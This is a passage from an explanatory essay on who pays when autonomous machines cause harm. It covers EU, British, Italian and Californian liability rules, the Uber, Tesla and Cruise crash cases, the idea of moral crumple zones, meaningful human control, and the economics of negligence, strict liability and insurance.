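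The directive offers the least protection in the case that worried Matthias, where a learning machine does something that nobody could have foreseen. The maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the machine was under its control. This is hard to prove, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this maker knew. But if the maker succeeds, the family may have nobody to blame and receive no compensation. National laws can differ on this defence, which Finland will continue to exclude and Germany keeps, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

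A good safety record could also complicate the claim. If the machine poisons fewer tenants than technicians do, its maker can argue that a machine that misreads one flame in a million visits is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The family can reply that a machine has obviously malfunctioned if it mistakes an unlit burner for a lit one. The directive doesn't settle which argument should win, so the courts will have to decide.

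Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December. At least four of the 27 states finished in time. In late summer, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October. German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where a state is late, a family suing a company must generally rely on the old law, because a directive binds governments and not private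 firms.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But that act mainly regulates how companies build, sell and use AI systems, and does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

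Italy has gone further on its own. Since September 2026, omitting the required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system has been a crime there if the omission endangers life. Injured people can also claim directly from a liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

### Britain and California

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving car only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. Ministers must set safety principles that require authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

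An injured pedestrian would claim from the car's insurer. Under a 2018 act, the insurer has to pay if the car caused the accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The pedestrian therefore gets paid without proving a defect, and the insurer, which can afford experts, argues with the maker about the software. Most of the 2024 act is not yet in force, and the government has been aiming to bring it into force in the second half of 2027.

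None of this would help the tenants, since a boiler machine is not a road vehicle. British product liability still follows the European rules of 1985, which leave it unclear whether software alone is a product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, opened a consultation in October 2026 on applying strict liability to software and AI systems. It expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that Northern Ireland had reported no significant progress by September.

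In California, a company needs a permit from the state's motor vehicle department before it can run driverless cars, and it must show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. People who are hurt sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

Traffic offences were harder to assign. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice carries no fine, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend a company's permit, and it showed it was willing to use such powers when it banned Waymo from freeways in November.

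### Who has paid so far

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had set Volvo's emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash.

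In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The next year, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the car's safety driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but they also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

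In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and the driver, George McGee, 67 per cent responsible. McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo in April 2019 using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

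The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the victims. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

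Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026. The company argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims reply that the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to McGee. A manufacturers' association supports Tesla and says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Three state attorneys general want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (快科技, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

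Under the new European rules, if a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims all of their compensation, not a third of it, and could then try to recover some of the money from McGee. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, and they usually value such losses at far less than American juries do.

Even $243 million is only about one day's revenue for Tesla, but the company faces up to $14.5 billion in similar claims and has been settling cases before they reach a jury (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)). A threat to its sales had a more visible effect. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department found that Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" misleadingly and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there within about two months.

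Cruise lost much more after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. California suspended its permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Cruise also admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Having so much to lose didn't prevent the crash, and may have made it harder for the company to be candid afterwards. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

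### Blame and the nearest person

Vasquez's case may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system she had little control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

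One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the controls had sent the signal to shut it. The operators also believed that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Early accounts focused more on their mistakes than on the panel, which couldn't show whether the valve was open or shut.

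Vasquez is a less clear example, because she had a brake pedal and her job was to watch the road. But that meant waiting for rare failures, which people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Uber could have planned for this, and by removing the second crew member it lost someone who might have noticed that Vasquez wasn't looking. It seems fair to blame her for some of what happened, but harder to justify prosecuting only her.

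The Florida verdict shows that the person nearest the machine does not always bear all the blame, since the jury also held the manufacturer responsible. Britain's act goes further by giving the occupant full immunity while the car drives itself. She loses that immunity if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't respond in time. If the signal comes shortly before a difficult junction, she could be blamed for a crash she had little chance of preventing. Her protection will depend largely on how much warning regulators require and whether they test it with people who have been reading or are half asleep.

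One proposed remedy is to make sure that somebody has meaningful human control. Campaigners introduced the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
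- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

Suppose a supervisor in a call centre approves every ignition for 40 boiler machines. Her screen shows a green light and a button, and she has ten seconds to decide. She is formally in control, but she can't tell a good decision from a bad one, so the second condition for meaningful control fails if the supplier points to her as the person in control. To meet it, she would need the actual readings, the training to interpret them, enough time, and the freedom to refuse without losing pay. An engineer who chose the gas threshold and knows its limits might meet the condition without being present.

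More human control can make a machine less safe, since a supervisor who can override the gas detector may do so because the tenants are cold. It may also be impossible to find one person who understands enough of a large learned system. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and override it, but lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. He warned that oversight rules can make a bad system look acceptable.

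### What a liable firm will pay to prevent

Even when the right firm is held liable, liability gives it a reason to prevent accidents only if it has the money to pay for the harm. Suppose a supplier's machines have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. An extra gas detector would cost $4,000 a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying.

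A supplier that has to pay for the whole harm will buy the detector. But if it can pay only $2 million before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $2,000 a year, and halving the risk saves it only $1,000. The detector costs $4,000, so the supplier doesn't buy it, and the tenants remain exposed to a danger that was cheap to reduce.

The outcome also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, the detector removes only half of the supplier's expected loss, because the supplier still pays for accidents that happen despite it. Under negligence, it removes the whole expected loss, because a supplier that buys the detector has taken reasonable care and doesn't have to pay for those accidents.

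| What the supplier can pay | Yearly saving from the detector under strict liability | Yearly saving from the detector under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $5 million | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $10 million | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The supplier buys the detector if doing so saves it more than $4,000. It must therefore have more than $8 million to lose under strict liability, but only more than $4 million under negligence. With $5 million, the amount that California requires of driverless car companies, it would buy the detector only under negligence. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that firms with limited assets can take more care under negligence for this reason. But the result assumes that a court can tell afterwards which precautions the supplier should have taken, which may be difficult with learned software. Negligence would also leave the family with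 nothing if the accident happened despite the detector.

Compulsory insurance can deal with both problems. An insurer covering the full $10 million would have to charge about $10,000 a year without the detector and $5,000 with it, plus its own costs. Even a poor supplier would save money by buying the detector. This works only if the insurer can check that the detector is installed and estimate how much it helps, and a new kind of machine has few past accidents on which to base that estimate. The EU directive doesn't require insurance, but it allows states to set up funds for the victims of insolvent firms, which would help the family but give the supplier no extra reason to be careful.

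Rich firms may also skip the detector if they expect to escape some claims. Carbon monoxide poisoning can look like flu, so investigators may not trace every case to the machine. If they trace only half, a supplier that could pay every claim in full still saves only $2,500 by buying the detector. Some economists defend punitive damages because doubling the award in the cases that are traced would restore the $5,000 saving. Juries don't usually calculate punitive damages this way, and nobody knows what share of harms from driver assistance systems goes unclaimed.

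### What a payment leaves out

In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 people in England who were taking legal action over medical treatment given to them or a relative. Many wanted money, but they also wanted to know what had happened, to have someone admit it, and to make sure it didn't happen to anyone else. Most who had received an explanation thought it was poor. People who sue may not be typical of everyone who is harmed, but their answers suggest that a family could win its case and still not get much of what it wanted.

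A settlement can prevent a public explanation of why a machine caused harm. In February 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine that was blocking lanes on a California motorway, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. A judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed part of the case to go ahead, but Tesla settled before trial on confidential terms, IT之家 reports. The public therefore lost a chance to hear the company's engineers questioned under oath, though the family presumably received money.

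Trials can uncover more information, though not always easily. In the Florida case, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, and the victims' lawyers obtained it only after a hacker recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. The European disclosure rules should help families get documents, but they don't provide anyone who will talk to the families.

Lawyers often advise companies not to apologise, in case a court treats the apology as an admission. England and many American states have passed laws to reduce that risk. These laws can't make an apology sincere, and one ordered by a court would probably mean little to a grieving family.

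Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to investigate accidents involving self-driving cars. Like air accident investigators, they will try to establish what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, without assigning blame. A couple whose daughter died could learn from the inspectors why the car hit her, and receive everything the insurer owed them, without anyone from the company behind the car speaking to them.
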